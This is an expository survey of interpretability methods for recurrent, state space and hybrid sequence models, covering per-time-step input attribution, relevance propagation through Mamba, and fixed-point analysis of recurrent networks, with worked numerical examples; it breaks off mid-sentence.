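# Interpretability methods for time-varying and sequential models

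## What changes over time in a model, and what an explanation has to cover

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Many of the networks it studies are sequential models, which process their input in order, one piece at a time, such as the words of a conversation or the hourly load on a power grid. The output at any step depends on earlier steps, so an explanation of a single output has to account for those steps too.

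Research on interpreting sequential models is older than the language models that now dominate it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it back to work such as Jeffrey Elman's in 1991. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most, to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed the words of a sentence. Other researchers in the 1990s converted such networks into finite automata, simple machines with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Most of the tools in use today were developed around the transformer, which was introduced in 2017. They usually assume that a model's weights are fixed, and they examine its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) one at a time. Barez and colleagues still list transfer to models other than transformers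 among the field's open problems.

### How sequential models keep the past

Two equations describe a sequential model:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = G(h_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t and y_t is the output. The hidden state h_t is the numbers the model carries between steps as its summary of the past. F updates the state, and G turns the state into an output. Model families differ mainly in what they use for h_t.

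In a recurrent neural network, h_t is a list of numbers of fixed length and F is a learned nonlinear function. A state space model (SSM) also has a state of fixed size, but its update is linear in that state: h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t. Early SSMs used the same A and B at every step. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced what became the best-known SSM language model, in which the current input sets these coefficients. Gu and Dao made this change to improve performance on tasks such as copying certain tokens (words or pieces of words) scattered at random among filler. On that task, a layer with fixed coefficients scored 18.3%, and one with input-dependent coefficients scored 97.0%.

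Attention, the core of the transformer, stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every past token instead of summarising the past. At each step it compares a query from the current token with all the stored keys and takes a weighted average of the values. This still fits the equations above if h_t stands for the whole store, but the store grows with every token. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls this "eidetic" memory and contrasts it with the "fading" memory of an SSM, which has a bounded size and loses detail as the sequence gets longer.

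Hybrid language models combine attention layers with recurrent layers, which are either SSMs or linear attention, a variant that folds past tokens into a state of fixed size. Hybrids are no longer rare. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven leading open-weight models as of September 2026. Five contain recurrent layers, and all eleven keep some way of retrieving individual tokens. The paper's headline count, 17 hybrids among 27 releases in 2026, uses a wider definition that includes models mixing short-range and long-range attention. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), linear attention in hybrid models helps to build the query that ordinary attention uses for lookup. A map of attention weights would then show what the model retrieved but not how it formed the query.

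Looped transformers apply the same block of layers repeatedly to one input, so they are recurrent in depth rather than along the sequence. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic version as h_0 = P(x), h_{r+1} = F(h_r), y = G(h_R), where r counts passes through the block. In this version, the state changes R times, with no new input, before the model produces an output.

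### A model with one number for its memory

Much of the difficulty already shows up in a model whose hidden state is a single number:

h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t

Let a lie between 0 and 1. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives

h_t = b·x_t + a·b·x_{t−1} + a²·b·x_{t−2} + …

so an input ten steps back has weight b·a^10. For a = 0.9 that is about 0.35b. For a = 0.5 it is about 0.001b. Suppose an analyst studies the model while a is 0.9 and reports that the reading from ten hours ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. Someone then retrains the model, and a comes out at 0.5. The report now overstates the old reading's weight by a factor of more than 300, and nothing in it gives the error away.

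In Mamba and its relatives a varies at every step, without any retraining. The power a^10 then gives way to a product of the ten values that a took along the way:

weight of x_{t−10} in h_t = b·a_{t−9}·a_{t−8}·…·a_t

If b also varies, its value at step t−10 replaces b. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived the general form for Mamba and arranged the weights in a grid, with a row for each output and a column for each input. This grid looks like an attention map, and several methods that treat Mamba as if it were a transformer start from it.

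One small factor in the product removes nearly all the influence of earlier inputs. For example, nine factors of 0.9 and one of 0.01 leave a weight of about 0.004b. Gu and Dao's model does this by design. They show that with a one-number state and suitable settings, its update becomes h_t = (1 − g_t)·h_{t−1} + g_t·x_t, where the input determines a gate g_t between 0 and 1. A token that pushes the gate close to 1 makes the factor 1 − g_t close to 0, which erases nearly all of the previous state.

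The order of the factors matters as well. If five of the last ten factors are 0.9 and five are 0.5, the input ten steps back has weight 0.018b whatever their order. But the input five steps back has weight 0.59b if the 0.9s came last and 0.03b if the 0.5s did. An analyst of such a model therefore has to work out the weight of the input five steps back separately for each sequence.

### The basic tools

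*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides current methods into those that find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour and those that change the behaviour by acting on that part. A few tools come up repeatedly.

An attribution is a score for how much one input, at one time step, contributed to a prediction. In the scalar model with constant a, the obvious attribution for the input ten steps back is its weight times its value, b·a^10·x_{t−10}. Many methods require the scores to add up, so that a baseline value plus all the scores equals the prediction. (The word has wider uses too: *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also lists methods that attribute behaviour to internal components or to training data.)

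A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. In the scalar model with b = 1, a = 0.5 and inputs of only 0s and 1s, an unbroken run of 1s starting from h = 0 takes the state to 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and then 1.94, so the rule "h is above 1.9" detects that the input has been on for five steps. With a = 0.9, the same rule is met after three steps. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

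Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to untangle this. It rewrites an activation v as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary D. Training looks for the dictionary and the feature strengths z that minimise

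‖v − D·z‖² + λ·R(z)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The penalty R, weighted by λ, keeps most of the strengths at zero, so the result is short enough for a person to inspect. The language model stays frozen.

Activation patching tests causes by running the model on two inputs, replacing an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from the other, and checking what happens to the output. In a recurrent model, the time of the swap matters as much as the place. A change to the scalar model's state shrinks to 35% of its size after ten steps if a is 0.9, and to 0.1% if a is 0.5, so a patch can seem to have no effect because the analyst checked too late. Steering uses the same kind of access to change the model's behaviour, by shifting activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) treats patching as a way to isolate which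 components carry out a computation, and steering as the step from understanding a model to changing it.

All of these tools raise the question of faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation describes what the model computes, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person. Anyone can check this for the scalar model, where the correct weight is b·a^10. For a model with billions of weights, nobody has a correct answer to compare against, so researchers rely on indirect tests and disagree about them.

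### Four things that can change

The data can change while the model stays the same. Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022) distinguish two forms of it in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. In real drift, that relation changes, as when an income that used to predict repayment no longer does.

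Drift breaks the assumption that the data sample behind an explanation still resembles the model's current inputs. Attribution baselines often come from such a sample, such as the model's average prediction over past cases. If the model is frozen, its prediction for an old case doesn't change, and the old scores remain correct relative to the old baseline, but the "average applicant" in that baseline no longer represents the people applying now. Probes and SAEs have the same weakness because they are also trained on a sample of data. Under real drift, an attribution can also remain perfectly faithful to a model that no longer predicts outcomes correctly.

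The hidden state changes at every step by design, but an explanation can't assume that one description of the state will do for every input and position. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, split the output of Mamba layers into exact contributions from each component of the state and found that which half of the components one would need to keep depended on the text. In the most affected layers, a set chosen once from other passages gave about twice the error of a set chosen for the passage being tested. This comparison favors the second set, because it was chosen using the test passage itself. A simpler measure of how much the leading components differ between kinds of text fell short of the threshold Bhattacharya had preregistered. The important components therefore shift with the text but are not wholly replaced. The shift came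 mostly from the term that corresponds to *b* in the scalar model. The step size, which governs *a*, contributed almost nothing, so an analyst who tracked only the rate of forgetting would have missed the shift.

SAEs have a related problem. Their training objective sums errors over tokens, with no term that links one token to the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that features are independent over time. But language-model activations depend heavily on what came before, and they are non-stationary, meaning that their statistical properties change as the text goes on.

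The meaning of an internal direction can change within one context, so that the same probe reading stands for something different. This is distinct from the ordinary changes in state that make a factuality probe give different readings for true and false statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. After they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model, the direction reversed for questions on that topic, with non-factual answers now on the "factual" side, even though the weights had not changed. Questions about basic science stayed roughly where they had been, so a check on general questions would not have caught the reversal. Probes, SAE features and steering all depend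 on a direction keeping its meaning once it has been identified.

The weights can change too. Developers continue to train models after release, online systems update with every batch of data, and some architectures adjust "fast weights" while they read. An explanation made before such a change describes a model that is no longer in use. Haug and colleagues give a short proof that updates can make attributions out of date. If the scores plus the baseline must equal the prediction, and an update changes the prediction for some case, then the baseline or at least one score for that case must change too. Updates can also break probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training because the model had re-encoded the information they were built to detect. The information was still fully recoverable, so it would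 have been wrong to conclude from the probes' accuracy alone that the model had lost it.

These changes often happen together. When a bank retrains its credit model because its customers have changed, both the data and the weights are different. If the attribution scores then change, the bank cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two caused the change.

### Seven views of what to explain

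Researchers disagree about which part of this an explanation should describe. Some score the inputs, giving each reading at each time step a number for its share in the prediction. Others treat the update F as a dynamical system and look for the states in which it settles. A more ambitious aim is to recover the algorithm as a program or automaton that a person can follow and that does what the network does. Language model researchers mostly adapt transformer tools, such as attention maps, probes and patching, to recurrent and hybrid designs. Another approach builds time into the features by changing the SAE's objective to take account of earlier tokens. Some forecasting researchers prefer to design models that compute with named concepts from the start. Where the data and the weights keep changing, there is a case for updating the explanation for as long as the model is in use rather than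 trying to finish it.

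## Scoring the inputs at each time step

A doctor who gets an alarm from a mortality model wants to know which measurement set it off and when it was taken. An engineer who gets a fault alarm from a plant wants to know the same about its sensor readings. Input attribution gives each variable a score at each time step, so 48 hourly readings of 32 variables produce a grid of 1,536 scores.

The case for scoring inputs at each time step is largely practical. Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) developed *TimeSHAP* to explain bank fraud models that they could sometimes reach only through an inference API, which returns predictions and nothing else. The method works under that restriction and for any architecture that turns a sequence into a prediction. Fraud analysts can also check its output. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the model's score was 0.84. A change of account settings four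 events before the transaction under review accounted for 0.48 of that score, and the transaction itself for 0.001. A login and another transaction followed the change of settings, a pattern analysts knew from stolen accounts. Across many sequences, the client's age scored unexpectedly high, and a later audit found more false alarms for older clients.

### Attributions by hand

A scalar model h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, uses its final state as its prediction. If the state starts at 0, the readings 4, 0 and 2 produce the states 4, 2 and 3. The readings have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 in the final state. Multiplying each reading by its weight gives the scores 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the prediction of 3. Raising a to 0.9 changes the scores to 3.24, 0 and 2 and the prediction to 5.24, so the oldest reading's share of the prediction rises from a third to 62%.

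The middle reading scores 0 in both cases, but only because these scores compare each reading with 0. With a = 0.5, an analyst could equally compare it with:

- the variable's average in the training data, say 1, for a score of 0.5·(0 − 1) = −0.5
- the average of the reading and its two neighbours, which is 2, for a score of −1
- the previous reading, which is 4, for a score of −2

All of these scores are correct for this model, but they measure different things because each comparison value defines the absence of the reading differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about comparison values (baselines) in general. For a linear model, the two best-known methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, both reduce to the weight times the difference between the reading and its comparison value, so their scores differ only if the comparison values do.

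The example also shows why methods built for single inputs fail on recurrent models. The last reading supplies 2 of the predicted 3, and the remaining 1 comes through the hidden state. Varying only the current input while holding the state fixed misses that 1. Treating the state as an extra input assigns the 1 to the state but doesn't show which reading it came from. Bento and colleagues considered both options but chose to vary the whole sequence instead. In their fraud model, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average, and earlier events contributed the other 59%.

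### Integrated gradients on a series

In a nonlinear model, a reading has no fixed weight. Its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that reading, depends on all the other readings too. The gradient can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even if that reading caused the output to reach that level.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan dealt with this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) by averaging the gradient along a path. Let x be a series with T time steps and D variables, F the model's output for the chosen class, and x′ a baseline series of the same shape. The score for variable d at time t is

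IG_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} − x′_{t,d}) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_{t,d} dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real series. In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a finite number of points on the line. The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they sum to F(x) − F(x′).

For time series, the usual baseline is zero everywhere, so the path consists of the series αx. If the data are raw vital signs and a patient has a pulse of 80 and a temperature of 37 °C, the model receives a pulse of 40 and a temperature of 18.5 °C halfway along the path. If the analyst first standardises the data, zero stands for each variable's training average, and the path flattens the record towards a constant line, but no real patient's readings stay constant for two days. The model has never trained on series like these, so its training doesn't constrain the gradients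 there.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) raise a second objection in *TIMING*: the path used by integrated gradients scales all readings by the same factor, so the ratios between neighbouring readings never change. The gradients therefore don't measure how the model's output changes when the relation between one hour and the next breaks down.

A better baseline helps only partly. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard model of chaotic, weather-like motion. It counts an explicit baseline as an advantage because the baseline makes the question clear. But it warns that a straight line between two physically possible states can pass through states with no physical meaning.

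### TIMING

Jang and colleagues keep the path but leave parts of the series at their real values. Let M be a grid of 0s and 1s with the same shape as x, where 1 marks the cells that shrink towards zero and 0 the cells that stay as they are. Their partly masked version of integrated gradients is

MaskingIG_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d} · M_{t,d} · ∫₀¹ ∂F(α(M⊙x) + (1 − M)⊙x)/∂x_{t,d} dα

where ⊙ multiplies the grids cell by cell. The TIMING score is the average of this quantity over random grids, counting only those in which the cell being scored shrinks.

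A simpler version, RandIG, decides for each cell independently whether it shrinks. This leaves single real readings scattered among shrunken ones. TIMING retains whole segments instead, which preserves short runs of real data. Running the full integral for every grid would be slow, so the algorithm draws one new grid for each point on the path:

1. Choose a value of α and multiply the whole series by it.
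2. Draw 50 random segments, each covering one variable for 10 to 48 time steps, and put the original readings back in those places.
3. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's probability, and set it to zero in the restored cells.
4. Repeat with the next α and fresh segments.
5. For each cell, add up the gradients, divide by the number of times the cell was left shrunken, and multiply by the reading.

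The segment settings are the defaults. On a grid of 48 hours by 32 variables, they leave somewhat more than half of the cells at their real values at any one α.

For the scalar model, TIMING gives the same scores as before, 1, 0 and 2, because the model's gradient is the same everywhere. TIMING and integrated gradients differ when readings interact. Suppose a model multiplies two readings, both equal to 2, and outputs 4. Integrated gradients shrinks both together and gives each a score of 2. If TIMING shrinks the first reading while the second stays at 2, the first scores 4. If it keeps the second at 2 half the time and shrinks both the other half, the first reading's average score is 3. By symmetry the second also scores 3, so the scores sum to 6 although the output is 4.

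Jang and colleagues acknowledge this loss of completeness and accept it in order to examine many contexts. A TIMING score is therefore a signed measure of how strongly the output responds to a reading, not a share of the prediction. The series along the path are also still unrealistic. At α = 0.1, for example, a raw pulse of 80 inside a restored segment drops to 8 at the segment's edge.

In the intensive-care cases where the model correctly predicted death, TIMING gave its highest scores to lactate, which doctors know as a warning sign. This makes the explanation plausible to a clinician, but not necessarily faithful to the model.

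### Removing a value and filling the gap

Another family of methods removes part of the input, runs the model again and records how the output changes. A trained network usually cannot accept missing values, so each method has to replace what it removes. The best-known methods for time series date from 2020 and 2021 and differ mainly in the replacement they use.

TimeSHAP replaces a removed input with the variable's average in the training data. Its scores are Shapley values, which come from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff among players. If every input starts at its average and the real values are restored one by one, an input's Shapley value is the change in output when its own value is restored, averaged over all possible orders. The players can be events (all variables at one time), features (one variable at all times) or individual cells (one variable at one time).

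The number of combinations doubles with every added event, and the median sequence in the fraud data had about 139 events. Bento and colleagues therefore prune old events before scoring the rest. Their algorithm cuts the sequence just before the latest event and treats the two parts as the only players. The score of the older part needs just four runs of the model:

score(old) = ½·[f(old only) − f(neither)] + ½·[f(both) − f(recent only)]

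If the size of this score is below a threshold, the algorithm merges all the older events into one player. Otherwise it moves the cut back by one event and repeats the test. With a threshold of 0.025, the median sequence shrank from about 139 players to 14, few enough to run every combination within the budget of 32,000 runs.

The test applies to the older part as a whole, so two old events that push the prediction strongly in opposite directions would pass it, and the merged block would hide their separate effects. TimeSHAP also groups cells, giving separate scores only to those whose event and feature are both important.

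A later intensive-care study adapted TimeSHAP to explain the prediction at every time step rather than only the last one. A model that forecasts the next 24 hours may rely on different readings for the first hour and the last, so *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate set of scores for each forecast step. It treats every cell, meaning one variable at one time step, as a player. A climate dataset with 14 variables and 24 hours of history has 336 cells and 2^336 combinations, which is too many to evaluate, so the method samples random orders of the cells and runs each one forwards and then backwards. If the forecaster is linear apart from a constant, one such pair gives the exact scores.

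TempShap scores each reading by its contribution to reducing the forecast's squared error, which an analyst can compute only after learning the true outcome. A reading that raised the forecast by 10 units therefore scores positive if it made the forecast more accurate and negative if it made the forecast less accurate.

*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) also produces scores for each past step and forecast step, in far less time than TimeSHAP or integrated gradients. It measures how far the model's internal representation moves as the input window slides forward. This requires access to that representation, which removes part of the practical reason for using input attribution. The movements are the same for every forecast step. Differences between forecast steps come only from a decay curve that Li and colleagues specify, so they are an assumption and not a finding about the model.

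A training average can clash with everything around it, such as a normal temperature in the middle of a fever. FIT, introduced by Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, fills gaps with samples from a second network trained to generate realistic readings from the patient's past. It also reverses the usual removal. To score a variable S at time t, it keeps the new reading of S and replaces all the other new readings:

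I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X_{0:t}) ‖ p(y | X_{0:t−1})) − KL(p(y | X_{0:t}) ‖ p(y | X_{0:t−1}, x_{S,t}))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term measures how much the prediction changed when the new readings arrived, and the second measures how much of that change S alone does not explain.

Suppose the predicted risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes the first term 0.83. If the new pulse alone would have raised the risk to 0.8, its score is the full 0.83. If it would have raised the risk only to 0.5, its score is 0.64. If it would have lowered the risk to 0.1, its score is −0.53, because the pulse alone approximates the new prediction worse than no new data does. FIT can also score a group of variables together, such as pulse and blood pressure, since their joint movement may be what matters.

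FIT compares only the predictions just before and just after a reading arrives. If a drug dose changes the prediction three hours later, the dose gets no credit. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT for such delays. The obvious approach is to delete the reading at time a and look at the prediction at a later time b. But neighbouring readings resemble each other, so the reading at a+1 would reveal much of what the deletion had hidden. WinIT therefore computes

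I(S, a, b) = i(S, from a to b) − i(S, from a+1 to b)

where each i is the change in the prediction at b when S is missing over the whole interval. A generator fills the interval using only data from before it. If a spike at time a caused the change at b, the first term is large and the second small. If the spike came earlier or later, the two terms are about equal and cancel out. WinIT then averages the score over all prediction times b within a window. It measures only the size of each change, so the user doesn't learn whether a reading raised or lowered the risk.

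FIT and WinIT scores depend on the generator as well as the model, so a poor generator can change the explanation even when the model stays the same. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) avoids this problem by filling each gap with real readings from similar windows in the record. Summing the scores over time identifies the faulty sensor, and summing them over sensors shows when the fault began.

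Dynamask, by Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, scores all the cells at once. It learns a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for each cell, and feeds the model the series

m_{t,d}·x_{t,d} + (1 − m_{t,d})·μ_{t,d}

where μ is the average of the same variable over nearby time steps. A cell with m = 1 keeps its reading, and a cell with m = 0 takes the local average. (Another version blurs the series with a Gaussian curve that widens as m falls.) Training minimises three quantities together: the change in the prediction, the mask's distance from one in which a chosen fraction of cells are 1 and the rest 0, and, if the user wants smooth explanations, the jumps in the mask from one step to the next. The user can then look for the smallest fraction that still reproduces the prediction to within a set error. Crabbé and van der Schaar call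 the result an extremal mask.

The local average removes sudden changes but keeps slow ones. If a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low but constant, the local average equals each reading, so masking a reading changes nothing. Because the mask is trained to select few cells, the reading's score then falls to zero, even if the model's prediction depends on that low level. Enguehard's *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) drops the fixed average and learns the replacement values along with the mask.

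### Passing relevance back through a Mamba block

An analyst with full access to the model can use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of perturbing the input. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network as relevance, one layer at a time. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs. The central rule, conservation, requires the total relevance to stay the same at every layer.

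The simplest form of LRP multiplies each input by its gradient. This conserves relevance in a linear layer without a constant term, but not in Mamba. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces the failure to three places in the Mamba block.

The most important nonlinearity is the recurrence itself, because the input sets the coefficients of the update. In the gated version of the scalar model, h_t = (1 − g)·h_{t−1} + g·x_t, suppose the previous state is 4, the new input is 1, and the gate g is the logistic function of 4.4x − 2.2, which rises from 0.1 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 1. The new state is 0.1·4 + 0.9·1 = 1.3. Gradient times input gives the old state a score of 0.4. The gradient for the new input is the sum of 0.9 from the direct route and about −1.19 from the gate, since a larger input would erase more of the old state. The new input's score is therefore −0.29, and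 the two scores sum to 0.11 instead of 1.3.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating the coefficients as constants during the backward pass. With g fixed at 0.9, the old state gets 0.4 and the new input gets 0.9, so the total is 1.3 again. At each step, the model then behaves like an ordinary state space model with those coefficients.

The second failure is in the SiLU activation, y = x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. Its gradient contains an extra term because σ(x) also changes with x. The repair is again to hold part of the expression constant, in this case σ(x). The third failure is in the gate at the end of the block, which multiplies the output of the recurrence by another function of the same input. After the first two repairs, both factors are proportional to the input, so their product grows with its square, and gradient times input counts the relevance twice.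 Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat half of the product as constant, which removes the doubling. Holding one of the two factors constant instead worked less well in their tests.

To apply the method, the analyst marks these quantities as constants in the code and then computes gradient times input as usual. The sum of the scores differs slightly from the output because constant terms in other layers also contribute to the output but belong to no input.

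A drawback of the repair is that an input gets no score for its effect on the gate. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) describes the repaired recurrence as letting relevance flow only along the value path. In the example, the new input gets a score of +0.9 for what it added to the state, but none for opening the gate, which erased nearly all of the old state.

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) also scores this second route. It works with VMamba, an image model that reads a picture as four sequences, and explains the difference between the model's output for an image and its output for a reference image. When two factors of a product both change, the method credits each with the effect of its own change plus half of the joint effect. In the scalar example, a reference input of 0 with the same previous state gives a gate of 0.1 and a new state of 3.6. The actual input therefore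 lowers the state by 2.3 relative to the reference, and the method splits this change into +0.5 from the input's value and −2.8 from the gate.

The same input therefore scores +0.9 under MambaLRP's rule, where the scores sum exactly to the current state, and −2.3 under MambaLIFT's, where they sum exactly to the change from the reference. Only MambaLIFT's score helps explain why the model forgot something. Even so, Kakati and Puhan found that a mechanism's share does not predict how much the output changes when someone intervenes on that mechanism.

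## Treating the hidden state as a dynamical system

Input scores show which readings affected a prediction, but not how the network processed them, and they cover one sequence at a time. Researchers who treat a recurrent network as a dynamical system study the update F to find where the hidden state goes from different starting points, where it settles, and how inputs move it from one stable state to another.

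A fixed point is a hidden state that the update leaves unchanged under a constant input. The scalar model h_t = a·h_{t−1} + b·x_t has one fixed point for each constant input x*, at h* = b·x*/(1 − a). With a = 0.5, b = 1 and x* = 2, that is 4, and the state's distance from 4 halves at every step. Once the input stops, the state sinks back to 0, so this model eventually forgets everything. A single nonlinear unit can do better:

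h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t)

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With no input, this unit has three fixed points, at 0, 0.96 and −0.96. If the state is at 0.96, an input pulse of −1 takes it down to 0.72, and it then climbs back. A pulse of −3 takes it to −0.80, after which it settles at −0.96, so the unit has stored one bit. The two outer fixed points are attractors, meaning that nearby states move towards them. The one at 0 is unstable and separates the states that end up at 0.96 from those that end up at −0.96.

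### Finding and reading fixed points

For a network with hundreds of units, an analyst has to search by computer. Running the network until it comes to rest finds attractors but misses the unstable points between them, which govern how the network switches. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds both. For a network that moves in steps, it works like this:

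1. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it passes through.
2. Choose a constant input x*, often zero.
3. Starting from many of the recorded states, adjust h to minimise q(h) = ½‖F(h, x*) − h‖², which is half the squared distance the state would move in one step. The weights stay as they are.
4. Collect the points where q is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
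5. At each point, compute the Jacobian J, a table of how strongly each unit's next value responds to each unit's current value.
6. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of J.

Slow points matter because a network needs to hold information only for as long as its task lasts. Under a constant input of 0.54, the one-bit unit no longer has a low fixed point. But near −0.71 its state moves by only 0.004 per step, so it stays close to that value for dozens of steps. On a ten-step task, this would serve as a memory just as well as a fixed point.

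The Jacobian gives a linear model of the network near the point: a small deviation δ from h* becomes roughly J·δ one step later. An eigenvector is a direction that J only multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ. After k steps, a deviation in that direction has |λ|^k times its original size. Writing this as e^(−k/τ) gives a memory length

τ = −1/ln|λ|

which is the number of steps a deviation takes to shrink to 37% of its size. It is about 9.5 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, 1.4 for 0.5 and 1,000 for 0.999. If |λ| is above 1, the deviation grows and the point is unstable. Complex eigenvalues mean that the state rotates.

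In the scalar model, the eigenvalue is a. The one-bit unit has an eigenvalue of 0.17 at each attractor, which gives a memory length of 0.6 steps, although the unit can hold its bit indefinitely. The formula measures how long a small deviation lasts near one fixed point, so here it greatly underestimates the memory of the whole network.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on three networks. The largest had 1,000 units and stored three bits, which pulses on three inputs could flip. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from every direction but one. To test whether the network used a saddle, they gradually strengthened an input pulse. The state came closer to the saddle and then crossed to the new attractor. Two other fixed points, with four unstable directions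 each, had no obvious use, so finding a fixed point doesn't prove that the network relies on it.

The second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at whichever of 51 frequencies a constant input selected. Its state circled a fixed point without settling there, yet the eigenvalues at that point predicted the frequency well in all 51 cases. The third network, with 100 units, averaged the last two input pulses and stored their values as a position on a sheet of slow points.

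### A line attractor in sentiment classifiers

These tasks were artificial. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained a plain recurrent network and three gated ones, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM), on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

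In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. With the input set to zero, the search found around 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. These points form an approximate line attractor. The state returns quickly to the line if pushed off it but hardly moves along it, so its position on the line can store a running total.

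Words like "amazing" moved the state towards one end of the line and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The linear model makes this precise. If a word x arrived k steps before the end of the review, its effect on the final state is approximately

Σ_i λ_i^k · r_i · (ℓ_i · J_in x)

Here J_in describes how the state responds to the input, and the sum runs over the eigenvalues of J. The left eigenvector ℓ_i determines how much of the word enters memory i, the right eigenvector r_i is the direction in which the network stores it, and λ_i^k is the fraction that remains after k steps. For the memory that decays most slowly, the left eigenvector separated positive from negative words, and the right eigenvector pointed along the line.

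The slowest memory lasted about 1,000 tokens, and the next two lasted about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. At the end of such a review, the slowest memory still holds 84% of the first word's effect, the next two each hold about 17%, and nearly all the others have faded.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism in almost every combination of network design and dataset (one plain network also oscillated) and summarised it as counting positive and negative words. But they chose their positive and negative test words using a classifier that ignores word order, so the match with those words can't show how the networks handle a phrase like "not bad". On Yelp, that classifier scored 93.4% and the gated networks scored 95% to 96%, so something beyond counting probably helped the gated networks. On IMDB, the classifier beat all four recurrent designs.

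The linear account also predicts the network only over short stretches. A linearisation around the nearest fixed point, started from the LSTM's true state, predicted the next state with an error of about 10%. When the linear model ran on its own, these errors accumulated, its path diverged from the LSTM's, and it classified reviews much worse. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task came within about 3% of the LSTM's performance, so the problem was the approximation rather than linearity itself. The line attractor explains what these networks accumulate, but this linear model cannot replace the LSTM.

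### Where linearisation fails

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies the method because it guarantees that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearisation near a hyperbolic fixed point. For a network that updates in discrete steps, a fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the linearisation has an absolute value of exactly 1.

Without that condition, the linear model can be wrong about whether a fixed point is stable. The updates h − h³ and h + h³ both have a fixed point at 0 with an eigenvalue of 1, so the linear model predicts that a small deviation will stay the same size, but it shrinks under the first and grows under the second. An ideal line attractor, one of the structures that matter most for memory, has an eigenvalue of 1 along its whole length, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks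 with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge this gap but report that it has not caused major problems in practice. The theorem also applies only near the fixed point, and doesn't specify how near.

A more practical objection is that fixed points assume a constant input. Under a constant input of 1, the one-bit unit has a single fixed point, at 0.995, and loses both of its memory states. The map of attractors and saddles with zero input therefore describes the unit between brief pulses but not under a sustained input. Sussillo and Barak chose the constant input to suit each task, using zero for the networks that received pulses and the frequency signal for the sine-wave network. They left continually changing inputs to future work.

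In text, the input changes at every step. To check whether their results depended on using zero as the input, Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised around the average word vector instead. The results were the same, but the average word vector was almost zero, so this was a weak test.

### Learning where to linearise

The standard procedure leaves an analyst with a list of fixed points and no rule for choosing between them at a given state. Smith and colleagues deal with this, and with the accumulating errors, by training a second model alongside the network. It is a switching linear model, which follows one linear rule at a time and changes the rule as its state moves. With s_t as its state, it computes

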